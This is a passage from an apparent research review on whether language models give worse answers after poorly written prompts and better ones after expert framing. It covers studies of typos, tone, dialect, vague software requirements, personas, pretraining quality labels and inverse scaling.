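In some of these tasks, a reply can mirror the prompt simply because it reuses the prompt's text. Someone who asks for corrections to a paragraph, for example, gets most of that paragraph back, organized the same way. The relationship also varied by task. In fiction, prompts with a richer vocabulary tended to get slightly worse replies.

Finally, the clumsy English came from machine translation from Chinese. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it matches how real learners write, and speakers of other languages make different mistakes. *Lost in Translation* is good evidence that assistants give moderately worse help after weaker prompts, but it provides much less evidence about the cause.

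### Typos and stray spaces in medical questions

Spelling is the easiest cue to isolate because a program can insert typos without changing anything else. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Medium is the Message* with 208 patient questions, 61 about cancer and 147 from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public. They made nine kinds of edit and gave the edited questions to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. From each reply they extracted advice on three questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether to see a clinician, and whether to have a test or referral.

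A model may give different advice when asked the same question twice, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which advice changed between repeated runs on the original text. In a second experiment, they edited 1,333 written cases, mostly from medical exams, and checked the models' diagnoses. The table shows results for seven of the edits, in percentage points relative to the unedited text.

| Edit | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly told to manage at home | Diagnostic accuracy |
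|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | +7.0 | +1.8 | −7.0 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | +6.4 | +3.1 | −8.7 |
| All lowercase | +6.0 | +4.6 | −7.7 |
| All uppercase | +5.4 | +2.9 | −8.0 |
| Uncertain wording | +9.8 | +2.3 | Not tested |
| Colorful wording | +12.9 | +5.9 | Not tested |
| Gender swapped | +7.8 | +5.1 | −7.7 |

The last row is the most useful control for author inference, because changing a woman to a man doesn't make the writer seem any less careful. The researchers had also removed cases where gender matters medically. Diagnostic accuracy still fell by 7.7 points, slightly more than after typos, so signs of poor skill in the text can't explain that drop.

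Memorization is one possible explanation. Most of these cases came from a public collection of exam questions, and a model that has partly memorized a question may do worse after any change to it. The edits may also have changed more than intended, since a small language model did the gender swaps. Typos themselves may also make answers worse, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

Gourabathina and colleagues report that the overall accuracy of the treatment advice did not change after the edits, although more patients who needed care were advised to stay at home. For typos, the increase in wrongly withheld visits and tests was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers describe the general finding as brittleness and don't claim that a given edit will reliably make advice better or worse.

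### A patient's tone and voice

Colorful wording had the largest effects in the table. This edit made the patient sound more dramatic or colloquial, and it lengthened the Reddit questions from 175 to 193 words on average. Unlike inserting typos, this kind of rewriting risks changing the clinical content. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) notes that its own reworded cases may hide or downplay clinical information. If that happened here, a change in the advice could be correct.

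*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,356 judgments by ten physicians on original and edited cases with those of five models. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians who read the original. On unedited cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colorful wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, lost at most 3.6 points after any edit, though it started with the lowest accuracy.

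The researchers then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority view was the same before and after the edit. Across two edits of tone and two of gender, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 1.3 for MedGemma, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but a figure near zero was almost guaranteed because the researchers had chosen cases on which the majority view didn't change. The models' losses suggest that altered medical facts can't explain the whole effect, although a case can change in ways that matter without reversing a yes-or-no decision.

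The errors went in different directions in the two experiments. In 2025 the edits led models to withhold care from people who needed it. In 2026 most models tended to recommend unnecessary visits and tests, and the edits often made this worse. The comparison is loose because the models and measures differ, but the difference may fit better with unstable reading of unfamiliar text, which could push the advice either way, than with a consistent reaction to emotional patients, such as taking them less seriously, which should push it one way.

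Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, changed much more of the text. They had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial and work strain, and a patient who speaks in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models answered the exam question after each version. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinician's voice, 54.6% for the strained patient's and 53.1% for the other patient's.

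In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia explains that he does not see phantoms or spirits, where the clinical version has "no hallucinations". Given the clinical version, 8 of 11 models chose the right disease. Given the patient's wording, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, in which visual hallucinations are typical. They seem to have reacted to the mention of spirits and missed the denial. A model can make this reading error without expecting a less competent answer to follow.

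The retellings differ in more than voice. The patients' versions were more than twice as long, usually added some clinical detail, and gave the age as a number only about half the time. But in 84 cases the retelling happened to include the entire original text, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than for the clinical voice. That gap came from the added story, with its voice and extra details, since no facts were missing.

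Singh and colleagues also tested ways to narrow the gap. Asking models to reason step by step raised accuracy for every voice but did not significantly narrow the gap in any model. Telling them to ignore the patient's way of speaking narrowed it by 14%. It worked better to have the model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case, then answer from that rewrite without seeing the original. Among the 11 models that could do this reliably, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points.

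So the models had some ability that they weren't using, much like Codex after buggy examples. The reason is unclear, because a rewrite removes both the evidence about who is speaking and the metaphors and family matters that make the facts hard to find. A rewrite that removed only one of these would separate their effects.

### Dialect and politeness

Unlike typos, dialect features aren't mistakes, because they follow the dialect's own consistent grammar. If a model gave dialect speakers worse answers because it predicted less competent writing, it would be inferring skill from social group.

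Singh and colleagues cite Ziems and colleagues, who found that dialect lowered the performance of language-understanding systems, and Hofmann and colleagues, who found that dialect alone brought out covert prejudice in language models' decisions. The second finding resembles author inference, since the model infers something about a person from how they write. But it concerns biased decisions about speakers rather than worse answers to their questions.

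We can tell the two apart with reasoning problems, because the correct answer is the same in every dialect. If a model does worse on the dialect version, prejudice against the speaker isn't enough to explain it. The model either misread the problem or produced weaker reasoning after that kind of text. Having it restate the problem in standard English before solving it would help show which happened, as the clinical rewrites partly did for the patients' stories.

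Politeness is a poor guide to a writer's skill, since both experts and beginners can be polite or rude. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues and by Dobariya and Kumar as evidence that politeness and tone significantly influence how models respond. Any effect of politeness could come from forum text in the training data, if polite questions there tend to get fuller replies. It could also come from assistant training, which rewards replies that people like.

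Adding exclamation marks changes a prompt's tone without changing its words. *The Medium is the Message* found that added exclamation marks changed the advice on managing at home 6.8 points more often than a repeated run did, about as much as typos. They also lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5.2 points, the smallest drop among the seven edits tested on the written cases.

### Vague software requirements

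In programming, a poorly written request can change what a correct answer is. In *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) studied "requirement smells", signs of poor quality in the description of what a program should do. They used 74 requirements for four simple games and rewrote some with typical flaws. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote each game five times from the clean version and from four versions with increasing numbers of flaws. Each requirement had its own automatic tests.

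Some of the flaws affect only style. One rewrite uses the passive voice and no longer names the player as the one who decides, but a reader can easily work that out. Other flaws remove information. In a clean requirement for the dice game, the player with the most points wins, but the flawed version requires only that "one player shall be the winner". Another flawed requirement omits an exception for the number 2. A programmer can only guess what is missing, so a failed test may be weak evidence of poor code.

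The clearest declines were in three of the games. DeepSeek-V3's average pass rate fell from 88.0% to 77.6% on the dice game and from 64.3% to 52.9% on Snake. GPT-4o's fell from 72.5% to 57.5% on the card game Scopa and, less sharply, from 71.4% to 67.1% on Snake. GPT-4o's rate on the dice game and DeepSeek-V3's on Scopa fluctuated without a clear trend. On Arkanoid, a brick-breaking game, both models stayed near or above 90% throughout.

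None of these trends was statistically significant after Villamizar and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. The correlations between the number of flaws and the pass rate could not have been significant, whatever the size of the effect, because each used only five points, one per version of the requirements. Five values can fall in 120 orders, and only two of those consistently rise or consistently fall. Even a perfectly consistent decline therefore has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017, and the corrected threshold was 0.0033. The null result for these correlations isn't evidence that flawed requirements are harmless.

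Comparing stylistic flaws with flaws that remove information would test author inference more directly. Villamizar and colleagues compared flaws of meaning, grammar and word choice, and found that no category was consistently worse. But each game had only two to four flaws of each kind, and the categories don't separate flaws that remove information from those that don't. The missing exception for the number 2, for example, counts as a flaw of grammar even though it removes information.

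### Reading levels across countries

The most widely applicable figures on how prompts and replies match come from Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analyzed a million conversations from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand each prompt and each reply. The researchers averaged these estimates by place and found that the prompt and reply averages were strongly correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. They say this suggests that how people prompt Claude determines how effective it can be.

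The correlation is very high, but it doesn't support that conclusion. Places differ in what people ask about, and that alone could produce it. Appel and colleagues report averages for two kinds of request. Software development had a reading level of 13.8 years for both prompts and replies, and Claude judged 61% of those conversations successful. Requests about managing everyday life had a reading level of 9.1 years for prompts and 9.4 for replies, with a success rate of 78%. If people in two countries made only these two kinds of request, with the same averages for each kind, the country with the larger share of software requests would have higher reading levels for both prompts and replies.

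| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Software requests | 80% | 20% |
| Everyday requests | 20% | 80% |
| Average reading level of prompts | 12.9 years | 10.0 years |
| Average reading level of replies | 12.9 years | 10.3 years |
| Success rate | 64.4% | 74.6% |

If phrasing made no difference in either country, every software question would get a 13.8-year reply however the user worded it. Country A would still have both the more advanced prompts and the more advanced replies. Any other country with a mixture of the two would fall on a straight line between them, so the correlation across countries would be exactly 1, even though rewriting a prompt in better English would not improve the reply.

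Country A also has the lower success rate. Reading level measures how hard a text is to understand, not whether it is correct. A wrong answer about tax law may take more schooling to understand than a good explanation of how to unblock a sink. In the actual data, success fell across countries as the schooling needed to understand the prompts rose, and Appel and colleagues suggest that more educated populations attempt harder tasks. Across US states, success rose with the schooling needed, but the relationship was no longer significant once they controlled for other differences.

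Averaging by country may make the match between prompts and replies look closer than it is for any one person. Each country contributed at least 200 conversations, so cases where a plain question got a learned reply, or the reverse, largely cancel out. Claude also rated both the prompts and the replies, and a question about enzymes puts technical words in both. Even a match within a single topic could be accommodation, meaning that the model adapts its reply to the reader. Experiments in which users state their education test this more directly.

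A later report by Anthropic (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Using data from one week in February 2026, it compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged the longer-term users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after also controlling for the model, the country and the type of use.

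Anthropic suggests that people may learn to get better results with practice. It also acknowledges that early adopters may differ from later ones in lasting ways, and that people who had poor results may have left. Even if practice is the cause, it may have taught users skills other than writing better prose, such as attaching the right file, asking for one thing at a time or pointing out a mistake in the first reply.

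## Does asking for expert work raise its quality?

If signs of poor skill in a prompt lower the quality of the output, signs of great skill might raise it. The easiest such sign to add is expert framing, which is prompt text saying that the writer, or the model itself, is an expert. Guides to prompting often recommend it, for example by putting "You are a leading cardiologist" before a question about the heart.

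In the mixture formula, expert framing is evidence about the author type *a*. It should improve the output only to the extent that such framing appears with good work in the training text. Developers can make this link much stronger by labeling training text with its source or quality. They can then supply the best label when they want good output.

### Early results with expert framing

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) worked with GPT-3, a base model. They wrote that it resembles a "superposition of authors" rather than one author, because its probabilities cover all the ways anyone might continue the prompt. They therefore recommended prompts that fit the continuation the user wants and rule out the others.

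They tested this on translation from French to English. One prompt gave the French phrase and then the line "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". A plainer prompt put "French:" before the phrase and "English:" after it. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sizes of GPT-3.

| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
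|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Colon format, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colon format, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The masterful translator prompt scored far above OpenAI's format, but so did the colon format, which doesn't mention skill. Compared with the colon format, the masterful translator prompt scored 3 points higher with the smaller model and 0.4 points lower with the larger one. Most of the improvement over OpenAI's format therefore came from making it clear that an English translation should come next. With OpenAI's format, GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of translating.

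Another of their prompts shows that when a base model continues a story about an expert, the expert need not be a good one. The story is about a machine that finds the person, living or dead, real or fictional, who is best qualified to answer a question. The question is how to make advanced AI safe, and in the printed example the machine names Elon Musk. The narrator is surprised, having expected a philosopher or a computer scientist.

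*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested assistant models on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were a certain kind of person. For a question about high school computer science, this person could be an expert in that subject, in another science or in an unrelated field.

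Vicuna-13B, a small open model, did best when asked to answer as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert from the same broad field, and worst as an expert from another field. ChatGPT showed the same order. The matching persona also tells the model the question's subject, which could help by itself, but the order held with MMLU's official prompt, which names the subject for every persona.

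These results show that the choice of persona matters, but not that expert framing helps, because every prompt contained a persona. The closest baseline was a set of neutral personas, such as "person" and "average student", and ChatGPT did as well with those as with expert personas from the same field. Asking a model to answer as an average student may lower its score, which would make the expert personas look better by comparison.

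Expertise had a larger effect on written descriptions. Salewski and colleagues asked for 45-word descriptions of types of birds and cars, removed the names, and had a separate image model use the descriptions to classify photographs. ChatGPT's descriptions worked about twice as well when the persona fitted the subject (an ornithologist for birds, a car mechanic for cars) as when it didn't. Descriptions written with the fitting persona tended to include more detail and more of the features that distinguish one type from another.

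*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the short claim with a full description of an expert. For each request, GPT-3.5 described a suitable expert, following three examples, and then answered the request with that description in its prompt. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones. It preferred the expert version in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary one in 23%.

This comparison didn't measure correctness separately, and the expert answers were longer, averaging 138 words against 108. Length can make an answer look more thorough to a grader. When a fixed sentence told GPT-3.5 to imagine being an expert in the field, its answers averaged 109 words, so that instruction alone didn't make them longer.

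The descriptions also supplied content for the answers. For a request about the structure of an atom, the description of the physicist mentioned electrons in shells, electromagnetic forces and the strong nuclear force. The expert answer ended with those two forces, which the ordinary answer left out. A user who listed the same topics without mentioning a physicist might have received much the same answer.

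### Comparisons with no persona

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave nine open assistant models 2,410 MMLU questions, either with no persona or with one of 162. The no-persona condition provided the baseline that Salewski and colleagues lacked. Of the personas, 112 were occupations, such as lawyer or software engineer, and the rest were relationships, such as mother or friend.

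No persona significantly improved accuracy over the bare question. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Personas from the same field as the question scored 0.4 percentage points higher than other personas, a difference of about ten of the 2,410 questions. Salewski and colleagues found the same order, but the effect here is very small and doesn't show an advantage over the bare question.

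Zheng and colleagues also tried prompts that named the reader instead of the writer, such as "You are talking to a lawyer". These did slightly but significantly better than prompts that told the model it was the lawyer. If models used these prompts to infer the answer's author, we would expect the opposite, because describing the author gives more direct evidence than describing the audience.

Picking the best persona for each question after seeing the results would raise accuracy significantly, but much of that gain could be luck, because the model gets 162 attempts at a four-option question. If it gets a question right under just 2% of wordings, and the attempts are independent, it will get it right at least once in 162 attempts 96% of the time. The gain therefore doesn't show that the right expert was available for every question. The methods that Zheng and colleagues tried for choosing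 a persona in advance mostly did little better than a random choice.

Any change of wording can alter a model's answers, so a fair test must also measure how much the answers vary between prompts that mean the same thing. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) does this by using paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as personas, assuming that any differences between their results come from the wording. We can credit an improvement to a persona's expertise only if it is larger than this variation.

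*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested expert prompting on reasoning benchmarks and found an average improvement of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). This result and ExpertPrompting's could both be right, because the retest measured accuracy, whereas Xu and colleagues measured which answer GPT-4 preferred.

Tests with harder questions and newer models gave a similar result. In *Playing Pretend* (2025), researchers at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs tested six models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject of the question made no significant difference to accuracy, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling a model that it was an expert in the wrong subject sometimes lowered accuracy.

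### Better manner without better recall

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) help reconcile these findings by measuring both knowledge and open-ended writing. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with a long one.

The study tested open-ended answers with MT-Bench, a set of requests in eight categories, and had another model grade each answer from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores in five categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning (by 0.40), extracting stated information from a text (by 0.65) and STEM (by 0.60). Scores fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in math.

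The pattern depends on the model. The next table gives the change from no persona to the matching expert persona in the paper's main comparison, for three assistant models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Category | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Roleplay | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
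| STEM | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Math | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |

Qwen and Llama showed a similar division between categories, but Mistral got worse in all of them. The individual figures are also uncertain. Extraction rose by 0.20 for Qwen here, compared with 0.65 in the headline result. Qwen's coding scores were 7.40 and 6.75, with margins of 0.58 and 1.0, so their ranges overlap widely.

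Hu and colleagues attribute the division to when a model learns each ability. It learns facts in pretraining, and learns to follow instructions about tone and format later, when it is trained as an assistant. They suggest that a persona strengthens instruction-following but weakens factual recall. Their categories fit this explanation only loosely. For instance, they count reasoning without examples as an ability from pretraining, yet the reasoning scores of Qwen and Llama rose with a persona.

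A prompt can't add facts to a model, but it can indicate which kind of answer the user wants, and that is enough to explain the gains. In one example, the user asked for an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a quarterly report. With no persona, Qwen wrote a short, correct email that scored 7. With a writing persona, it added a subject line, a polite opening and a list of points to comment on, and the email scored 9. Qwen could presumably have written the fuller email without the persona, which only made that version more likely.

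An exam question leaves much less for a persona to determine, because the wording specifies which fact is needed and the format fixes the form of the answer. The persona can help only if the model has learned the right answer but would otherwise give a different one. As with random labels, a test that counts only the most probable option may also miss small effects.

This doesn't explain why accuracy fell. On MMLU's social science questions, Llama's accuracy dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, but a model that had forgotten everything could still get about 25% by guessing among the four options. Failing recall therefore can't fully explain the drop, and part of it probably has another cause, such as answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognize.

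The losses also had little to do with expertise. In this comparison, Qwen scored 71.7% on MMLU with no persona, 69.0% with the matching expert persona, and 66.9% on average across the study's twelve personas. So the extra text seems to lower scores whoever it describes, as damaged input would, and a matching expert offsets some of that loss in Qwen. In Llama, the matching expert did slightly worse than the average persona.

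Two reasoning models showed the reverse on open-ended requests. Every persona, whatever its field, raised their scores in reasoning, coding and STEM. Hu and colleagues think the added length triggered reasoning habits the models had learned in training. In an experiment that compared only an expert persona with no persona, this gain would have looked like an effect of expertise.

A model given a persona can also make mistakes in that persona's subject. Mistral was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it answered correctly that only one of the 36 outcomes gives less than 3, so the probability is 35/36. With a math persona, it added 3 and 6 to get nine such outcomes.

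### Training on the answers that a persona improved

Since personas help with some requests and harm others, Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a method to keep only the gains. The model writes requests suited to each of the twelve personas and answers each request twice, with the persona and without. It then compares the two answers twice, once in each order. The persona's answer is kept only if the model picks it both times, which guards against a bias toward whichever answer comes first.

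Hu and colleagues use the winning answers to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, so that the model writes in the same way when the prompt contains no persona. They also train a gate that switches the adapter on or off depending on the request. For Qwen, the gate switched it on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73–78% of requests in the safety tests.

Qwen's average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 8.74 to 8.99, although putting the matching persona in the prompt had lowered it to 7.16. The model selected the winning answers itself, so the training reinforces its own selections, which may not be correct. But Mistral's results suggest that an expert persona is more useful for generating training examples, which a developer can filter, than as a fixed part of the prompt.

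### Labels learned in training

PRISM links answers to a judgment of quality after pretraining, but other methods build such a link during pretraining. In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on documents that each began with a control code, a short label for the kind of text that followed. The codes included Wikipedia, Books and Reviews, and reviews also carried their star rating. A user who starts with the Reviews code and a one-star rating gets a hostile review.

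Keskar and colleagues also used the codes to infer where a text probably came from. They calculated how probable the text was after each code, then used Bayes' rule to find which sources were most likely to have produced it. This is the calculation behind p(a | prompt), with a source in place of an author type. It can be done explicitly with CTRL because the codes were part of the training text.

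A developer can label quality in the same way. Korbak, Shi and colleagues did this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using small models of about 124 million parameters. For toxic language, their method works as follows:

1. Split the training documents into sentences, and have an automatic classifier score each sentence for toxicity.
2. Choose a cut-off score. Insert a marker meaning "good" before each sentence below it and a marker meaning "bad" before each of the others.
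3. Train the model from scratch to predict the next token of the marked text. The toxic sentences stay in, so the model still learns from them, but it learns to expect them after the "bad" marker.
4. When using the model, put the "good" marker before the text it is to write.

The method cut the rate of unwanted text by up to a factor of ten, both with no prompt and with prompts chosen to provoke such text. The models did about as well as ordinary ones on other language tasks. Filtering out the unwanted text would also have kept the model from imitating it, but then the model could not have learned anything else from that text.

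The result with provoking prompts is the most relevant to prompt-matched quality, because it shows a label counteracting a bad prompt. But Korbak and colleagues labeled toxicity, personal information and departures from a Python style guide. None of these measures whether a statement is true or a program works. Labeling Codex's training code by quality, as Chen and colleagues proposed, would have come closer to measuring whether programs work.

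Web addresses are easier to collect than quality scores, and they carry some information about quality. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each document's source address in front of it for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinarily trained one while using a third less data.

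The addresses also worked as labels when added to prompts. Wikipedia's address reduced harmful output, and an invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved answers to general knowledge questions. No training document came from that site, so the model must have responded to the words in the address. This resembles expert framing, except that in training the text in this position had always named the document's true source.

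Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the label is missing. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), using artificial text generated by sets of grammar rules, with labels that indicated which rules had produced each document. When tested without labels, models trained with labels did better than models trained without them if the prompt was long enough to reveal the rules, and worse if it was too short.

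A likely reason is that a model given the answer at the top of each document gets less practice inferring it from the text. If this carries over to quality labels, a model trained with them could be worse than an ordinary one at judging an author from a short prompt when the user supplies no label.

### How much a claim or a label should count

The invented programmers, careful ones with bugs in 5% of their functions and careless ones with bugs in 40%, can show why a claim and a label might have such different effects. Suppose careful programmers open 2% of their files with the comment "written by an expert", and careless ones open 1% of theirs with it. Suppose that in another version of the collection, a reviewer marks 95% of the careful programmers' files and 5% of the careless programmers' files as good.

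| Top of the file | Probability that the author is careless | Predicted bug rate, first function | Predicted bug rate after one buggy function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| Claim of expertise | 17.6% | 11.2% | 27.1% |
| Reviewer's mark | 2.2% | 5.8% | 10.4% |

The effect of the claim of expertise or the mark depends on how much more often it appears in careful programmers' files than in careless programmers' files. This ratio is 2 for the claim and 19 for the mark. If both groups claimed expertise equally often, the claim would have no effect. On the web, the ratio for such claims may well be close to 1 or below it, since advertisers and cranks also call themselves experts, and real experts often discuss the subject without mentioning their expertise.

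Enough evidence from the code can outweigh even the reviewer's mark. After three buggy functions, the predicted bug rate in a marked file is 37.2%, not far below the 39.8% for an unmarked file. Korbak and colleagues avoided this problem by marking sentences instead of whole documents, so that each marker described the text right after it. If the reviewer marked each function separately, with the same reliability, a good mark on the fourth function would lower its predicted bug rate from 39.8% to 3.4%, whoever wrote it.

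Most of the results agree with this account. Claims of expertise improved accuracy little, while the markers worked even after hostile prompts. Maia-2, which received a player's true rating with every position in training, also plays very differently depending on the rating. ChessGPT is an exception, because its moves hardly changed with the ratings in its game headers, even though those ratings were reliable. A label has no effect if the model hasn't learned to use it, even if it would be strong evidence to an ideal predictor.

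The same results may instead arise because assistant models already answer exam questions about as well as they can, which would leave expert framing nothing to improve. In the invented example, suppose assistant training had raised the weight on careful programmers to 98%. The predicted bug rate would then be 5.7% before any claim, and even proof that the author was careful would lower it only to 5%.

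Some of the evidence favors this explanation. In the Wharton tests, personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often lowered accuracy, so the persona in the prompt did affect the models' answers. We would expect this pattern, in which personas lower accuracy but don't raise it, if the models were already near a ceiling. But assistant training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model asked to be a toddler may give wrong answers because the request calls for them.

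A ceiling effect can't explain the results for GPT-3, which had no assistant training. The prompt claiming mastery scored little better than the colon format, and no better in the larger model. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 for that model with 64 examples, so it could probably translate better than either prompt showed, although Reynolds and McDonell's reproductions scored lower than OpenAI's figures.

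Assistants don't always perform near their best. They diagnosed patients' accounts more accurately after rewriting them as clinical cases. Telling them to ignore the patient's way of speaking helped much less, and asking Codex for correct code did little when the prompt also contained buggy examples. These prompts asked for good work rather than claiming expertise, but the results suggest that adding a sentence to the prompt helps little even when the model could do much better.

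## Do larger models match a poor prompt more closely?

Larger versions of Codex lost more percentage points to buggy examples than smaller ones did. Yet, as McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling*, they also wrote more correct code after those examples. The answer to the question therefore depends on what we measure. We can look at correctness after a poor prompt, at the gap between that score and the score after a good prompt, or at the ratio of the two scores. The ratio gives the share of its good-prompt performance that a model keeps. In an invented example, the measures disagree:

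| Model | After a good prompt | After a poor prompt | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 9% | 1 point | 0.90 |
| Large | 40% | 28% | 12 points | 0.70 |

The large model is the better choice for someone who can't improve a poor prompt, because it gets three times as many answers right as the small model. But improving the prompt also helps the large model far more, since the poor prompt lowers its score by 12 points.

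The ratio comes closest to measuring sensitivity, because the gap tends to grow as scores rise. But the ratio is misleading when guessing earns points. On a four-option test, a model that falls from 50% to 25% has a ratio of 0.50, even though it may now be guessing every answer.

### Why size could widen or narrow the gap

A larger model may detect cues that a smaller one misses, so it may write worse code after a poor prompt. In the invented collection of careful and careless programmers, a model that couldn't recognize bugs would write a correct function 84.5% of the time, whether or not the opening functions were buggy. A model that recognized every bug would be a better predictor, but it would write a correct function 91.6% of the time after three correct ones and only 60.2% after three buggy ones.

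That calculation assumes both models can write every kind of function equally well. In practice a larger model has also learned more, so fewer of its mistakes come from inability. It may also be better at inferring what the user wants, which would narrow the gap.

McKenzie and colleagues describe a task on which both effects seem to occur. Each prompt contains ten correctly answered questions about whether someone was right to accept a bet. In all ten, the good bets won and the bad ones lost, so judging by the odds and judging by the result give the same answers. In the final question, a man accepts a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins.

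Small models guessed, while larger ones tended to approve of the bet, which means they had picked up the coincidence in the examples. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly, and the largest models in Google's PaLM series increasingly did too. The examples contained no errors, but models could follow the same pattern with errors, first becoming able to notice them and later to set them aside.

### Unwanted imitation

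The betting task came from a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find cases of inverse scaling, in which models do worse at a task as they get larger or train for longer. They received 99 entries, gave prizes to 11 and sorted the winners by likely cause. One cause, which they call unwanted imitation, is that a model reproduces the fallacies, misinformation or prejudice in its training text. Larger models are better at predicting patterns, so they should also be better at reproducing the bad ones.

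Only one winning task fell into this category. Each question gives two premises, for example that John has a dog if he has a pet and that he doesn't have a dog, and the model must answer whether it follows that he has no pet. It does, but people often get this form of argument wrong. Small models were nearly always right and larger ones nearly always wrong. However, the correct answer was "Yes" every time, so a small model that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100% without following the argument. The trend later reversed. GPT-4 was almost always right, and the two largest PaLM models improved, though the largest still did worse than the smallest.

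McKenzie and colleagues place TruthfulQA in the same category. Lin and colleagues published this set of questions in 2021, choosing ones that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The larger models of the time answered fewer questions correctly than the smaller ones. That seems to have changed. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), where models revised their answers over several rounds, large models were no longer behind on a short version of TruthfulQA, though small models often came close to their accuracy. Size may not be the reason for the change, because later models were trained differently and some may have been trained on the questions.

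TruthfulQA is also weak evidence about poor prompts. Its questions aren't carelessly written, and the result compares models on one set of prompts, so it doesn't give a gap or a ratio between good and poor prompts. The result suggests that the models were imitating what many people say about a subject, regardless of who was asking.

In another winning task, by contrast, larger models matched flawed text less closely. The prompt asks the model to repeat sentences exactly, and the last sentence contains an oddity, such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the misspelling, while larger ones corrected it more often. In two series of models, further training on human judgments made this worse. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on what the prompt contains.

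### Flipped labels

Wei and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, using demonstrations with consistently swapped labels. Small models mostly kept using the labels in their ordinary sense. The largest models followed the swap much more readily, and their accuracy, measured against the original labels, could fall below chance.

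The larger models did worse on correctness, but a model that adopts a consistent swap has learned from the prompt. The misspelled sentence wasn't part of a consistent pattern, since the earlier sentences in that prompt were all normal. This may be why size had opposite effects in the two experiments.

Later results don't show that matching increases steadily with model size. In experiments by Halawi and colleagues, accuracy after swapped labels was 78% of accuracy after correct labels for GPT2-XL, 57% for the larger GPT-J and 73% for the still larger GPT-NeoX. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still got more than half the answers right after eight flipped demonstrations, whereas a model that had fully adopted the swap would have scored near 20% or lower. Li and colleagues found that current assistants also extend false rules to new questions, but they compared models from different developers, so their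 results can't isolate the effect of size.

### Errors planted in a running total

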